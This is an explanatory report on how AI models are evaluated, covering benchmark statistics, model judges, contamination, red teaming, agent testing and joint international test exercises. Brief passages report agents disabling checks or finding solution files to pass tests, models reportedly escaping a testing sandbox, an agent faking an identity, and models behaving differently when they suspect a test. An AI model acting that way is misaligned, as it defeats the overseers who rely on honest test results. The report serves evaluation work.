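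The questions should also cover safety. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) distinguishes requests for harmful output from harmless-looking requests that carry a high risk of unintended harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. For the bank, one customer might ask for help forging a payslip, while another might ask in good faith whether to stop paying a different loan. A test with only the first kind of request would miss bad advice to honest customers.

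The bank then fixes the prompt and the settings, and records them:

- the exact version of the model and the company that runs it, because the same model can perform differently on different services;
- the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each word;
- the reasoning effort, or how much working the model does before it answers;
- whether the model's safeguards are on.

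NAAIMES notes that answers still vary somewhat at a temperature of zero, for example because of how a provider batches requests.

Whether both models should get the same prompt depends on the purpose of the test. If the bank has already settled on a prompt, it should use that prompt for both. If it wants to know what each model can do at its best, it may adapt the prompt to each one. The scoring has to be the same in either case.

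Adapting a prompt is a form of tuning, so the bank has to do it on questions that are not in the final test. NAAIMES calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Its rule of thumb is to use 70–80% of the questions for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but it says the absolute number of questions usually matters more. On a 500-question benchmark, that split would leave only 100 to 150 questions for the final test. A score of 82% on 100 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points either way, compared with 3.4 points on all 500. The bank therefore writes 600 questions, tunes on 100 and keeps 500 for the final test.

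Next, it collects several answers to each question and decides how to combine them. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, and the bank samples five answers:

| Rule for counting a question as correct | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| At least one of the five answers is right (called pass@5) | 99% |
| Most of the five are right | 68% |
| All five are right | 8% |

The first rule suits a programmer who can try five suggestions and keep the one that works, but not the bank, whose customers will see one answer and act on it. The bank should report the average share of correct answers, perhaps with the share of questions on which all five answers were right.

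Finally, the bank runs the test on a few questions to find bugs, then on all of them, and keeps every input and output. Reading the failures matters because a model can score low for reasons other than ability, such as giving the right answer in a format that the scoring program does not recognise, or refusing a harmless question.

### When a gap between two scores means something

Suppose the first model gets 82% on 500 questions and the second gets 79%. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies from one sample of questions to another. For a score *p* on *n* questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is 1.7 percentage points for the first model and 1.8 for the second. The standard error of the difference is √(1.7² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points.

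The 3-point gap is therefore 1.2 standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about 23% of the time, so the result does not show that either model is better. The bank would need roughly 1,400 questions for each model before a 3-point gap reached two standard errors, the usual minimum for concluding that two models differ.

This calculation treats the two sets of questions as separate samples. If both models answered the same 500 questions, the bank can compare them question by question, as in the McNemar test described earlier. If the first model got 25 questions right that the second got wrong, and the second got 10 right that the first got wrong, the same 3-point gap is about 2.5 standard errors. This is fairly good evidence that the first model is better on questions like these.

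NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy, which many test reports do not do. NIST's *New Report* defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy as performance on the larger population of similar questions. Suppose a model always gets the same 410 of the bank's 500 questions right and the other 90 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 82%, with no uncertainty. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by about 3.4 percentage points either way, because another 500 questions might have been easier or harder, and asking each question ten times would not reduce that uncertainty.

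If instead the model had an 82% chance of answering each question correctly, asking every question ten times would cut that margin from 3.4 points to about 1.1. Most models fall between these extremes. The bank cares about generalized accuracy because its customers will not ask exactly the questions in the test.

NIST also demonstrates a statistical method, the generalized linear mixed model, that estimates each language model's ability and each question's difficulty. It applied the method to 22 models on three benchmarks. The method often gave narrower margins of error than simple averages, but it requires more assumptions about the data. It can also show differences that averages don't. For example, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered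 the same question more consistently in the table set, but their scores varied more from question to question.

NIST found only a weak relationship between the estimated difficulty of science questions and the difficulty their writers assigned. A benchmark labeled "expert level" is therefore not necessarily hard for a model.

### Using a model as the judge

A program can score multiple-choice answers, but scoring free-text answers requires reading them. Human graders are slow and expensive, so testers often use another language model as a judge, which scores the answers against written criteria called a rubric. The judge makes mistakes, and these can badly distort the result when the kind of answer it is meant to detect is rare.

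Suppose a judge flags 6% of the assistant's answers as harmful. Staff check a sample and find that the judge catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 3% of harmless ones. If *h* is the true share of harmful answers, then:

0.06 = 0.80 × *h* + 0.03 × (1 − *h*)

This gives *h* = 0.03 / 0.77, or about 3.9%. Out of 1,000 answers, 39 are harmful, and the judge flags 31 of them. It also flags 29 of the 961 harmless answers, so nearly half of the 60 answers it flags are harmless.

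The correction depends on how accurately the two error rates were measured. If staff measured the 3% false-alarm rate on 200 harmless answers, the judge wrongly flagged six of them, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. The true share of harmful answers would be 5.9% if the false-alarm rate were 1.4%, but at 6.4%, false alarms alone could account for all the flags. Even after collecting 100,000 answers, the bank might not know whether its assistant gives harmful ones, because it checked too few of the judge's decisions.

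The judge's error rates can also differ between the models under test. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that the strongest judge of the time agreed with people over 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But the judges they tested tended to favour longer answers and could be swayed by the order of the answers. If 3.9% of each model's answers are really harmful, but the bank's judge wrongly flags 3% of one model's harmless answers and 5% of the other's, it will report 6% for the first and 7.9% for the second, and the bank would reject the second model because of its style.

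NAAIMES therefore recommends checking the judge against human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests using prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the judge scores every answer, people score a random sample of them, and the tester corrects the judge's average by the difference between the two on that sample. For example, the judge might flag 6% of 10,000 answers. If it flags 30 (6%) of a random 500 and staff flag 20 (4%), the judge's rate is 2 percentage points too high and the corrected estimate is 4%.

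Free software now does these calculations. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a package that takes a spreadsheet of scores and returns corrected estimates with margins of error. In its developers' simulations, controlling false positives without losing the power to detect real differences was hardest at a sample size of 15. They also cite research in which prediction-powered inference performed poorly with very few human labels. Testers who try to save money by having people check only a dozen answers will probably get poor results.

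### When the model has seen the questions

Language models learn from huge collections of text, much of it from the internet, where many benchmarks are available. If test questions end up in the training data, which evaluators call contamination, the model may reproduce memorised answers instead of working them out. The effect on scores can easily be as large as the differences evaluators want to measure. For example, a model with a true accuracy of 79% would score 82% if it had memorised the answers to about one question in seven.

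Testers can check in several ways whether a model's training data included questions from the benchmark. A developer can search the training data for passages from the benchmark, but outsiders usually have no access to that data, and the search can miss translations and paraphrases. An outsider can give the model the first half of a question and check whether it produces the second half word for word. An exact match is strong evidence, but a model can also benefit from questions that it cannot recite. Testers can also change the names and numbers in a question and see whether the score falls.

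The most convincing way to check whether memorization has inflated a benchmark score is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Hugh Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on GSM8k, a popular public benchmark, with their scores on about 1,200 new problems written to match it. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to generate the old questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that memorization is part of the cause. However, many of the leading models scored almost as well on the new problems, so a benchmark's presence on the internet doesn't prove that a given score is inflated.

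A later case concerns SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults from public projects. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025), Shanchao Liang and colleagues gave models only the written description of a fault, with none of the project's files, and asked which file contained the fault. The models named the right file up to 76% of the time. On projects outside the benchmark, the best result was 53%. The 23-point gap is hard to explain unless the models had memorized something about the benchmark's projects, though some descriptions may also contain better clues.

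*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, recommends preparing for contamination when designing a benchmark. The simplest way is to keep the questions private, as NIST does in a testing programme it launched in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, the programme starts with models that process both images and text, and prevents them from being exposed to the test data in advance. But outsiders cannot inspect private questions for mistakes. Canada's AI safety institute has argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation and withholding only sensitive details such as dangerous datasets, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

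The bank is better placed than most because it wrote its own questions. It should still check whether the company running the model is allowed to train on the prompts it receives. If it is, the model could be trained on the bank's questions after the first test, which would contaminate the second.

### A red-teaming exercise

A benchmark test uses questions fixed in advance. In red teaming, people or other models try to make the system fail, choosing each attempt based on the results of earlier ones. BSI presents the two methods as complementary because a benchmark is scored against a predefined target, while red teaming relies on ingenuity.

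ISO/IEC describes 42119-7 as "technology-agnostic guidance" on red teaming for all types of AI system, covering risks, objectives, planning, execution, reporting and where red teaming fits in a system's life cycle. On red teaming, the 42119-8 proposal covers only attempts made through prompts, not wider security testing, so an organisation that follows only 42119-8 could still have an insecure server.

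An exercise like this for the bank's assistant would start with objectives taken from its list of risks, such as "the assistant reveals another customer's data" and "the assistant promises a loan that the bank has not approved". Each needs a definition of failure agreed in advance. Otherwise, the team and the developers will argue afterwards about whether "you should have no trouble getting this loan" counts as a promise.

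The bank then has to assign roles, because the published scope of 42119-7 does not list any. It needs testers who did not build the assistant, including some who know lending and some who know how the bank's customers write. Someone who is neither a tester nor a developer should rate the severity of each finding, because testers have reason to overstate it and developers to understate it. The bank also needs a person with the authority to stop the exercise if a problem arises, such as real customer data appearing.

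The testers then work through the objectives manually, with automated tools, or with both. Manual testing is better at finding unexpected failures, while automated tools can repeat a successful attempt hundreds of times with different wording. Repetition matters because a failure that occurs once in 200 tries may call for a different response from one that occurs every time.

The record should allow somebody else to reproduce each finding. It should include the version of the assistant, its settings, the full conversation, the severity rating and how often the failure recurred. ISO/IEC plans to align 42119-7 with the 29119 processes where appropriate, so the bank may be able to use the same incident reports that it already uses for other tests. The record should also include unsuccessful attempts and the hours spent on each objective, so that a reader can distinguish an objective that testers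 failed to achieve in 80 hours from one that nobody tried.

### Why finding nothing proves little

A failure found by a red team shows that the system can fail in that way, but the absence of failures is much harder to interpret. The rule of three would suggest that 300 attempts without a failure put the failure rate below about 1%, but it applies only if the attempts are a random sample of what the system will face. Red teamers' attempts aren't a random sample, because they try what they can think of in the time they have.

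Attackers may think of things the testers did not. They can also outnumber the testers, take months instead of days, and copy whatever works for one of them. If one approach in a million succeeds and somebody publishes it, the share of attackers who succeed can go from almost zero to almost 100% within a day. No estimate based on past attempts accounts for that. A report of no failures therefore supports only the conclusion that these testers, with the access and time they had, did not make this version fail.

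For the same reason, nobody has agreed on when a red team may stop. A fixed budget is practical but unrelated to the risk. Stopping after a set number of hours without a new finding lets a weak team stop sooner. Requiring the team to cover every risk on a list ensures breadth, but a single attempt at each risk would meet the requirement.

A more statistical approach is to estimate how many failures remain undiscovered, using a method biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose two teams work separately, one finds 12 failures and the other 10, and 6 are the same. The second team found half of the first team's failures, so it probably found about half of all the failures, which suggests a total of 20. Together the teams have found 16, leaving about 4. This estimate assumes that all failures are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones and miss the hard ones,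 so the true total is usually higher.

The bank can at least set its budget before the exercise begins and explain the choice. It should also reserve time for a second round after the developers make repairs. That round should repeat the old attempts and add new ones, because a repair may block little more than the exact wording in the report.

### What agents add

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of steps, using tools such as a web browser or a program that changes records. Suppose the bank now lets its assistant move repayment dates and send letters. Testers can no longer judge the assistant by its text alone, because it may tell a customer that it has moved a payment when it has not, or move the payment correctly but also cancel a standing order. Testers have to compare the accounts before and after the agent acts, including accounts it had no reason to touch.

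Testers therefore need a sandbox, a copy of the environment that is isolated so that mistakes do no harm. It is difficult to build one that is both realistic and secure. PYMNTS mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face's platform. Agents can also score well by cheating. NAAIMES lists cases in which agents searched for the answers online, found solution files left in the environment or disabled the checks that a program was supposed to pass.

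Long tasks leave more room for error. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and one mistake spoils the task, it will complete a 100-step task only 37% of the time. To complete the task 90% of the time, it needs to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. Agents that notice and correct their mistakes do better, so testers have to run whole tasks rather than multiply the success rates for single steps.

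An average score also omits much of what the owner of an agent needs to know. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models, in which researchers ran each task five times. They measured four properties besides accuracy:

- **Consistency:** whether the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with changed wording, changed data formats and technical faults.
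- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- **Safety:** whether it stays within set limits, and how much harm results when it does not.

The agents often handled technical faults well but could fail when somebody rephrased an instruction without changing its meaning. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, but an overall measure of the first three properties improved only slightly. The researchers call these findings preliminary, and newer models may do better. The distinction between fixed and random failures will remain useful, though, because the bank can send joint accounts to its staff if its agent always fails on them, but has to check every request if the agent fails on a different 10% each day.

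The Princeton researchers also found that errors in a benchmark's answer key can distort measures of confidence more than those of accuracy. An agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the key marks that answer wrong. Nearly every agent's predictability score improved on a corrected set of customer-service tasks.

No ISO/IEC document in this group deals specifically with agents. The next table compares how far the main texts go.

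| Text | Coverage of agents |
|---|---|
| 42119-7 (being drafted) | Red teaming of all AI systems, which includes agents |
| 42119-8 (being drafted) | Systems that turn text into text; the scope does not mention actions |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Automated benchmarks for language models and agent systems |
| NIST AI 200-2, TEVV-Athlon (draft) | A general framework for AI systems, including agents |
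| NAAIMES guidance | Excludes agent tests, though many of its practices apply |

NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026, and AISI reports that the institutes' network will pay particular attention to agents in its next guidance. NIST is also testing its own evaluation method, described in *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* (2026). The test case is a research agent that writes reports from a fixed set of documents. Model judges, which NIST calls probes, check each citation while the agent is working. One looks for claims that the source does not support, another for claims that leave out important qualifications, and a third for broad conclusions drawn from narrow evidence. For example, the agent may not write "proves" where the source has "suggests".

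This kind of checking is possible because the documents are fixed, so the tester knows everything the agent could have read. The tester cannot know this for an agent on the open internet. The probes also make errors, because they are model judges.

Agent tests also need maintenance. Ghosh (2026) argues in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that sharing tasks, environments and tools would let builders spend their effort on expert knowledge and on checking that the results support the claims. For the bank, maintenance would include updating the sandbox whenever its real account system changed, so that the tests still matched the system the agent would use.

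### Singapore's tests of deployed applications

Most benchmarks test a model, but customers use an application that combines the model with a prompt, a document search, filters and other software. In 2025 Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist firms that tested them.

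The foundation's report on the pilot (2025) describes several difficulties. The testers first had to work out which risks mattered for each application, because generic tests often had little to do with how it was used. Hardly anyone had suitable test data. Past customer questions, where they existed, rarely included enough unusual or hostile ones, so the testers had to create realistic cases, partly by hand and partly with AI. The testers often could not tell from the final answer alone why an application had failed. If the bank's assistant quotes the wrong interest rate, for example, the tester has to look at the intermediate steps to find out whether the search found an old price list or the model misread the right one.

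The other problem was scoring, because people could not read enough answers. Model judges were therefore necessary, but they required careful design and repeated comparison with human experts. The pilot's participants found that simpler and cheaper checks sometimes worked as well. For example, a short program can confirm that an answer contains the correct interest rate, without the error rates of a model judge.

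These were the experiences of a small group of volunteers, not measurements, and the pilot did not show that tested applications caused less harm. They are consistent with later advice from Singapore's AI safety institute, summarised by AISI, to build realistic test environments, measure both the result and how the system reached it, and combine fixed rules, model judges and people. Singapore has since turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. SmartCitiesWorld lists the sandbox and a "starter kit" for testing applications built on language models among the work behind 42119-8.

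## Whether a test result can be repeated and what it means

Laboratories that test water, steel or blood have long followed standards that help others judge how far to rely on their results. AI tests only partly meet four requirements of ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing and calibration laboratories: a laboratory has to use methods it has shown to be suitable, evaluate the uncertainty of its results, trace them to a recognised reference and, where possible, compare them with other laboratories' results. The ISO 5725 series provides statistical methods for such comparisons.

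A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can meet all of these requirements. It validates its method by adding a known amount of lead to clean water and checking that the instrument measures that amount. It reports a range, such as 8.0 ± 0.6 micrograms per litre. It calibrates the instrument with a solution whose lead content a national institute has certified, which makes the result traceable. From time to time, it and other laboratories measure portions of the same sample and compare results.

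### Repeatability and reproducibility

Repeatability is how closely results agree when one team repeats a test on the same item with the same method and equipment within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely results agree when different teams apply the same method to the same item with their own equipment. Machine-learning researchers often call a result "reproducible" if running the same code again gives the same number, but this is closer to repeatability.

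ISO 5725 expresses repeatability and reproducibility as standard deviations. The repeatability standard deviation, *s*ᵣ, measures the spread of results within a team. The reproducibility standard deviation is √(*s*ᵣ² + *s*ₗ²), where *s*ₗ is the spread between teams. If a model's score has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point between runs within a team and 3 points between teams, the reproducibility standard deviation is about 3.2 points. Two results differ by less than 2.8 standard deviations about 95% of the time, so two runs by one team should agree to within 2.8 points, but single runs by two teams only to within about 9. A buyer comparing scores from two suppliers' own test teams has to allow for the larger figure.

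### How far AI tests meet the four demands

Validating a test is difficult when it measures a quality such as helpfulness, because nobody can add a known amount of helpfulness to a model. Testers can train a model to have a particular fault and check that the test finds it, but this only shows that the test detects faults of that kind. They can also validate parts of the method, for example by comparing a model judge's ratings with those of human readers.

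AI testers can more easily meet the demand to state uncertainty, at least for one source of error, because a confidence interval accounts for the limited number of questions. It usually doesn't account for the choice of prompt, the settings or the scoring program, all of which can change a result more than the sampling of questions does.

Benchmark scores mostly lack traceability. They can be traced back only to an answer key that people wrote, which may contain errors. A public benchmark also makes a poor reference over time because it gets easier once its questions enter the training data, whereas measuring a lead solution does not change how much lead the next laboratory will find in it. The test item may also change if the company hosting the model updates it before a second team repeats the test.

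Comparisons between teams are rare, but government institutes have run three.

### What the joint exercises found

The ten-member network behind the NAAIMES guidance began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Under that name, it described its first testing exercise in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third. All three exercises were mainly about how to test models rather than how good the models were.

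| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (October–November 2024) | Llama-3.1 405B | Three public benchmarks: school arithmetic, reading comprehension and a multilingual test | English, plus 14 languages for the multilingual test |
| Second | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Up to 699 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get round safeguards | Ten |
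| Third, leakage and fraud | Two unnamed models acting as agents | 156 tasks per language | Nine |
| Third, cybersecurity | Two other unnamed models acting as agents | 119 hacking puzzles from two benchmarks | Not broken down by language |

In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean teams gave the same model the same arithmetic benchmark, GSM8K, and got scores of 96.4%, 94.8% and 89.9% respectively. The teams then shared their code and logs and found two causes for the differences. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and the teams had set different limits on how much working the model could write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

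The American and British teams reported uncertainties of 0.5 and 0.6 points, which match the standard error for the benchmark's 1,319 questions. The gap between the American and the original Singaporean result was 6.5 points, more than ten times either uncertainty. If a contract had set the pass mark at 95%, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in Britain and Singapore.

The reading test produced an even wider spread, though no team made a mistake. The British team gave the model basic instructions and got an F1 score of 73.3%. The American team asked it to reason step by step, spent more time improving the prompt and got 82.7%. The Singaporean team gave it basic instructions and four worked examples and got 77.5%. Each score is a valid measure of how the model performs with a particular prompt, so quoting a score without its prompt is misleading.

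Scoring was the main difficulty in the second exercise. Trial runs in English and Japanese gave consistent results, and the institutes then relied on a single run per language. But when people checked the model judge's verdicts, they disagreed with 18.9% of them in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and more than 5% in four other languages. The most common cause was an answer that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The judge often marked these answers as acceptable. The human verdicts also varied, because annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same case again.

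Agents were even harder to score. In the third exercise's tests of leakage and fraud, people disagreed with one judge in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and with the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than people, so a team that relied on them alone would generally have rated the agents as safer than people did. People also disagreed with each other, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

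The cybersecurity tests provide the best evidence on repeatability, because the agents tried each puzzle ten times. On the easier benchmark, one agent solved 45 of the 79 puzzles on some attempts but not others, and the other agent did the same on 39. A single run would have been a poor guide to which puzzles either agent could solve. The uncertainty in the average success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

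The effect of the settings depended on the model, so a tester cannot correct for different settings with a standard adjustment. When the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, the average score of one agent, Model E, fell by about 39% on the easier benchmark, while Model F's hardly changed. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models, but its charts and statistical analysis both show the drop for Model E.) Seah and colleagues suggest that other settings already kept Model F from choosing unlikely words. Changing the prompt lowered average scores on the same benchmark by up to about 6 points, though the effect was not significant in their statistical analysis.

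Faults in the tests caused some of the agents' failures. One puzzle's instructions misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A more capable agent might have worked around these faults, so not every failure can be blamed on the tests, but the scores probably understate what the agents can do.

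*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compares some of its model rankings with those from HELM, an earlier benchmark study from Stanford. On ten shared benchmarks, the average rank correlation between the two studies was 0.74, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On four others, where a program looked for an exact match in a free-text answer, it was 0.25. The HELM team had shown the models worked examples and the newer team had not, which probably changed the format of the answers. The averages are coarse because only three models were in both studies, and swapping two adjacent models out of three lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5. Even so, the results suggest that a difference in formatting can change which model ranks first.

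### Whether the test measures what its name suggests

Two teams can get the same result and still both measure the wrong thing. This is a problem of *construct validity*, discussed earlier in the case of an American system that used medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Benchmarks with names like "reasoning" or "safety" raise the same problem.

*Measuring what Matters* shows how rarely developers deal with it. The review started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened out all but 522. A team of 29 experts then selected and assessed 445 papers that introduced a benchmark. They found that:

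- 78.2% defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested;
- 53.4% presented evidence that the benchmark measured it;
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The other 52.2% of the definitions were widely agreed, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition (0.782 × 0.522). When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, averaging 0.52 after correction for chance. The review also leaves out papers published after 2024 and benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. But the share using statistics is so low that errors of this size would hardly change the conclusion.

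Desai and colleagues tested the validity of benchmarks with data from the models themselves. If the benchmarks are valid, two that measure bias should rank models similarly (convergent validity), and a bias benchmark should not rank them the way a reasoning benchmark does (discriminant validity).

Many benchmarks did not meet these expectations. Safety benchmarks for the same property often produced rankings that correlated weakly, but benchmarks for reasoning and for knowledge produced such similar rankings that they hardly measured separate things. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared property did. For example, a multiple-choice test of whether models refuse harmful requests grouped with other multiple-choice tests instead of with other refusal tests.

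BBQ, a benchmark for bias, is often the only bias test that companies report for a new commercial model. In one of its questions, Maria and John go to the gym, and the model has to say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly, and models' accuracy on BBQ followed their reasoning scores more closely than their scores on other bias tests. A supplier could therefore improve its "bias" result just by releasing a model that reasons better.

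Weak correlations do not prove that the safety benchmarks are bad. Bias in hiring advice and bias in jokes may be separate problems, in which case good tests of each should give different results. General ability may also raise scores on both knowledge and reasoning tests, even if each measures something real. The study can show that two tests with the same label are not interchangeable, but not why.

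### Social science or rough tests?

Social scientists have dealt with similar problems for decades, since nobody can observe democracy or intelligence directly. Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, propose borrowing their approach, which separates four levels. For the bank's loan assistant, these could be:

1. **Background concept:** the broad idea, "harmful advice".
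2. **Systematised concept:** an exact definition, such as advice that would cost a customer money or a legal right if they followed it.
3. **Measurement instrument:** 500 questions and the rules for scoring the answers.
4. **Measurements:** the score for each answer.

They argue that AI developers tend to jump from the first level to the third. The bank's engineers might download a set of "harmful" prompts about weapons and drugs and never test for bad advice on debt. A longer version of the argument, *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), adds that separating the levels lets people with other expertise take part. A debt adviser can improve the definition at the second level without knowing how a language model works.

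Automation adds to the problem. NAAIMES warns that scoring answers by machine can lead evaluators to favour properties that are easy to score automatically over the one they care about.

In practice, however, organisations have to make decisions now, often with little time or money. AISI reports that INESIA, France's institute for AI evaluation, advises evaluators to establish first which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. They can then start with a lightweight test and test more thoroughly only if it finds something. This is sensible when the result is far from the limit. If the limit is 5% and the assistant misstates repayment terms in 30 of 100 answers, the bank should not release it, and refining the test is unlikely to change that. If the assistant misstates them in 4 of 100 answers, the bank needs a much better test.

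A rough test is defensible if it is merely imprecise, but much harder to defend if it measures the wrong property, because even a large difference in BBQ scores may be weak evidence of bias. The bank can save money by asking fewer questions, but it should still define what it means by bias, which takes an afternoon's discussion.

### From the test to real use

A valid and repeatable result may still have low *external validity*, the degree to which a result holds outside the test. This risk is considerable for language models, since fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* used complete real-world tasks.

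The same test result can mean different things for users in different countries or languages. In the second joint exercise, a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* was meant to test whether models help with copyright violations. The Canadian annotators pointed out that the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so helping a Canadian user copy it breaks no law. The language a user writes in can also change what a test measures. Model B, one of the agents in the third exercise, seemed safer in Farsi than in English when ordinary tasks contained hidden malicious instructions. The Canadian annotators thought this was because it was worse at following the Farsi instructions, so they expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

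Test data can also differ from the data a system handles in use. Mathematics exams that ban calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them is a poor guide to how it handles the awkward numbers in a company's accounts. More than a quarter of the benchmarks in the review relied at least partly on whatever data was easily available.

Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested. One agent in the third exercise created a fake identity for a social security application and described the task as an exercise. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven such cases in English across the two agents, and attributed many of them to unrealistic tools. Tool design did not seem to be the cause in others, including the fake identity case.

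A model may suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. But if it behaves better when it suspects a test, the result will overstate how safe it is in use. If it treats harmful actions as harmless because they are simulated, the result may understate its safety. More questions or more runs would not correct either error. Testers can compare the model's behaviour on matched tasks with more and fewer signs of a test, or compare test results with records of real use. Neither method is conclusive, because the model may detect signs that the testers overlooked, and real users rarely set tasks that match those in the test.

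### A checklist for reading a test report

The table applies these points to an invented supplier who advertises a loan assistant as "96% safe". The right-hand column shows the kind of answer a buyer should be able to find in the test report.

| Question | Poor answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the supplier test? | "Our assistant" | The version, date, prompt, settings and safeguards |
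| Which property did it measure? | "Safety" | The share of answers free of advice that would cost a customer money or a legal right |
| Why should the test measure that property? | "It is an industry benchmark" | Debt advisers reviewed the definition and the questions; results agree with a second test of the same property |
| Where did the questions come from? | "A large dataset" | A random sample of 500 real customer questions that the developers had not seen |
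| Who or what scored the answers? | "An automated system" | A named model judge, with its error rates against human readers in each language |
| How uncertain is the result? | "96%" | 96% ± 1.7 points for the choice of questions, plus the spread between runs and between prompts |
| Has another team repeated the test? | "The result is reproducible" | A second team wrote its own code and got 94% |
| Which results are missing? | No answer | A list of failed runs, excluded questions and earlier versions, with reasons |
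| How does the test differ from real use? | "It is realistic" | It covers English only and no angry customers; the model mentioned a test in 12 answers |
| What is the pass mark? | "The assistant passed" | 95%, which the supplier set and justified before the test |

If a report's answers to the first five questions are poor, a buyer has no reason to examine its exact scores. If the answers are good but no second team has repeated the test, the buyer can treat the reported 96% as provisional and repeat part of the test with its own test questions before signing.

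## Where numeric targets exist: biometrics and functional safety

Biometrics and functional safety have the numeric targets that most AI test standards lack. Biometric certification schemes limit how often a face or fingerprint reader may accept the wrong person. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, limits how often such a system may fail dangerously. A laboratory can check most of the biometric limits by testing. The safety limits are often far too low to check this way, so engineers need other evidence, which is hard to get for a learned component.

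### Two kinds of error

A phone that unlocks by face compares a new picture with a stored one, calculates how similar they are and accepts the person if the score is above a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the phone wrongly classifies as a match, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it wrongly classifies as a non-match. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate but raises the false non-match rate.

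Neither rate is very informative alone, since a phone that rejects everybody has a false match rate of zero. The general test standard, ISO/IEC 19795-1, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), therefore requires reporting both rates over the range of thresholds tested. It also deprecates single-number summaries such as the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are equal. That threshold probably suits neither a bank vault nor a gym, which need different thresholds.

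Users often get several attempts, so the standard has two separate measures for the whole transaction, the false accept rate and the false reject rate. Suppose a fingerprint reader fails to match its owner 5% of the time and allows three attempts. If the attempts were independent, it would reject only one owner in 8,000 (0.05³). But someone with worn fingertips will probably fail all three times. Clause 9.5.1 therefore requires testers to measure these rates on real transactions with several attempts, not calculate them from single-attempt results.

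### How many people a test needs

An informative annex to the standard gives two rules for choosing the size of a test. The rule of three applies to tests that produce no errors. Under the rule of 30, a test needs at least 30 errors to give 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. This is because a count of 30 typically varies by about its square root, 5.5, from one test to the next, and about 90% of results fall within 1.645 times that, or 9 errors, which is 30% of 30.

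For example, 30 false non-matches in 3,000 independent comparisons put the true rate between 0.7% and 1.3%, a margin of 30% either side of the observed rate. Narrowing that margin to 10% would take 260 errors. If the expected false match rate is 0.1%, the tester needs 30,000 comparisons between different people to expect 30 errors. For these comparisons to be independent, each must use two new people, so the tester must recruit 60,000.

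Few laboratories can do that, so they usually compare each person with every other person. This gives 29,890 pairs from only 245 people, but the pairs overlap, and one person with a very ordinary face could cause many of the false matches. ISO/IEC warns that both rules overstate confidence for reasons like this.

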